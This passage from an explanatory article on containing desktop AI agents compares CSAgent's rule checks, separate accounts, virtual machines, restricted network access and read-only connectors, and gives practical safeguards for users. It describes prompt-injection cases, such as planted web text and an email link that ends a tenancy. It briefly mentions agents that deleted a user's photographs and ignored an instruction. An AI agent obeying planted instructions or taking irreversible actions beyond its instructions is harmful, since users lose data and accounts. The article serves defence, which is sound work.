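Similarly, the agent may write and send a new email only if the user has specified the recipients and the text is final. In general, if *P*(*f*, *i*) is the set of rules for action *f* under intent *i*, and *c* is the current situation, CSAgent allows the action only when

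*r*(*c*) is true for every rule *r* in *P*(*f*, *i*).

In CSAgent, a language model drafts the rules while developers are building the app, and the developers can correct them. When the user makes a request, another model picks the matching intent from a fixed list. It works from the user's own words, so text planted on a web page shouldn't affect the choice. Ordinary code then checks the rules. If a check fails, CSAgent asks the user or tells the agent what was wrong so it can try something else.

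CSAgent can also determine what a click will do, which most harnesses can't. Before an app is released, a model reads its source code and finds which code each button runs. When the agent tries to click at some position, CSAgent looks up the button there and applies the rules for that code. This would distinguish a button that opens the next page from one that confirms a deletion, even if both were labelled "OK". But it requires the source code, which companies seldom publish for commercial desktop programs, and the researchers tested it only on Android apps.

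In three sets of tests, CSAgent failed to block 1.97 per cent of attacks on agents using named tools, 0.11 per cent on agents using shell commands and 1.21 per cent on agents using Android apps. Gong and colleagues combine these into a headline figure of 99.36 per cent blocked. They use a geometric mean, which gives more weight to the best result; an ordinary average gives 98.9 per cent. For the shell and Android tests, they made the attacks themselves by pairing requests with actions that didn't match. CSAgent blocked all of these attacks after one round of revising the rules, but the same tests had exposed the gaps in those rules, so passing them is weak evidence that CSAgent would block attacks nobody has thought of.

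The rules also blocked legitimate work. On average, agents completed 9.33 per cent fewer tasks and took 6.83 per cent longer. The delay was 48.46 per cent in the named-tool tests, where the loss of completed work was also greatest. During attacks, the agent finished 53.75 per cent of its original tasks without CSAgent and 35.48 per cent with it. The researchers had set CSAgent to treat anything from email or the web as untrusted, so it stopped actions that relied on such information, even though a lot of office work consists of doing what an email asks. Real users could have approved some of those actions, but the test ended a task at the first failed check.

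Gong and colleagues offer a proof that CSAgent never allows an unsafe action if its rules cover every condition that matters for safety, but they acknowledge that complete and correct rules are unrealistic. A rule restricting deletion to temporary folders would probably have saved Davidov's photographs, which were stored elsewhere, but only if the system had checked the deletion inside the agent's script as well as the command that started it.

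### A separate account or machine

A cruder way to limit an agent is to run it under its own account, as in the Copilot Actions preview described earlier. Windows checks that account's rights whenever the agent opens a file, so nobody has to write a rule for each button. Microsoft says the agent also gets only a limited view of the user's desktop, and that this arrangement is more efficient than a full virtual machine for common operations.

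The protection depends on what the user shares with that account. Moving personal folders to another drive wouldn't keep out an agent that has permission to use them, because Windows keeps track of where Documents, Pictures and the other standard folders are (Windows Latest, 2025).

A virtual machine provides a stronger boundary but uses more memory and requires setting up a second system. Anthropic's Cowork normally uses one to work on files and run commands, but Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* points out that it does not use one for screen control. Users who want screen control inside a virtual machine have to set this up themselves and install the necessary apps there.

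Anyone who runs the agent in a virtual machine then has to decide which accounts to sign in to there. Leaving out the user's email account prevents the agent from leaking email but also from answering it.

Anthropic's built-in browser involves the same compromise. It starts without the user's logins, but users can import cookies, the small files that keep them signed in to websites. According to Anthropic, this option is on by default on company plans, except in organisations that have turned on its settings for American health-privacy law. Importing cookies makes the browser useful for real tasks, but it also gives the agent back much of the authority it lacked without the logins. Anthropic strongly advises against using this browser or its Chrome extension for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data.

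### The email link under each design

In the allotment example, Claude clicked a link in an email, and the council's website ended the woman's tenancy as soon as the page loaded in Chrome. The designs above would have handled that click differently.

| Design | What happens to the click | Does she keep the plot? |
|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | It stages changes to files, but the request to the council's website goes out as usual | No |
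| TClone with normal network access | Chrome opens inside the copied desktop and contacts the council | No |
| TClone with network access restricted | The page can't load | Yes |
| CSAgent | A rule could require that the user asked to follow the link | Only if the rules cover opening links |
| Separate account or virtual machine | The link opens in the agent's own browser | No |
| Email connector that can only read | Claude receives the message as text and has nothing to click | Yes, unless Claude opens the address with another tool |

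A separate account doesn't help here because the link contains its own code and works for anyone who opens it. It would have helped if the council had required the woman to sign in and she wasn't signed in on the agent's browser.

CSAgent's result depends on whether its developers regard opening a link as risky. Its analysis skips buttons that only open menus, to save computation, and a developer might skip links for the same reason. If the developer did write a rule for links, CSAgent would probably ask the woman before opening the page, because Gong and colleagues treated email as untrusted in their tests.

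Restricting the network protects the plot even if nobody foresaw the danger. Claude could still summarise messages that the email program had already downloaded, but it couldn't fetch new ones or do any task that needed a website.

### What a user can do now

YoloFS and TClone are research systems for Linux, and CSAgent is a prototype. Someone using Claude or Codex on a Mac or Windows PC can apply some of the same ideas by hand.

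A backup that the agent can't reach lets the user recover lost files. A desktop agent usually has the user's own rights, so it may be able to erase a plugged-in backup drive, and a synced folder passes its deletions on to other devices. A drive that the user unplugs after each backup avoids both problems. An online backup with its own login also works if it keeps old versions and the agent's browser isn't signed in to it. Programmers also need a copy of their Git history outside the project folder. Restoring a file or two before relying on a backup helps confirm that it works, and making a fresh backup before any large clean-up protects recent work.

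OpenAI advises giving Codex one clear target app or task at a time. An agent that can use only a spreadsheet program may still damage the spreadsheet, but it can't click into an email program and paste the figures there. Apps approved with "Always allow" stay approved after the task ends, so it helps to review the list in Codex's settings from time to time.

OpenAI and Anthropic advise closing sensitive apps, which takes their contents off the screen. In Claude, adding such an app to the denied list also prevents the user from approving it by mistake. A click elsewhere can still open a closed or denied app, so it is safer to sign out of it as well, or to lock it if it is a password manager.

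For web tasks, giving the agent a second browser without saved logins limits what it can do in the user's name, unless the user signs in to everything there as well. OpenAI also suggests a different browser, but so that the user can keep working in their own while Codex is busy.

A connector can restrict an agent more narrowly than any app approval. If a service offers read-only access to a mailbox, its servers will refuse requests to send or delete mail through that connection, even if the model makes a mistake or follows a planted instruction. The user has to choose that limited access when setting up the connector, and some services may not offer it. The limit applies only to the connector, so if the user has also approved the desktop mail program, the agent can still click "Send" there.

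When a task must end in an irreversible action, the user can do the last step themselves. The agent can write the email and leave it as a draft, or fill in the order and stop at the payment page. For a clean-up, it can move unwanted files into one folder for the user to check and delete a week later. This relies on the agent following the instruction, and Summer Yue's agent didn't, so the backup should come first.
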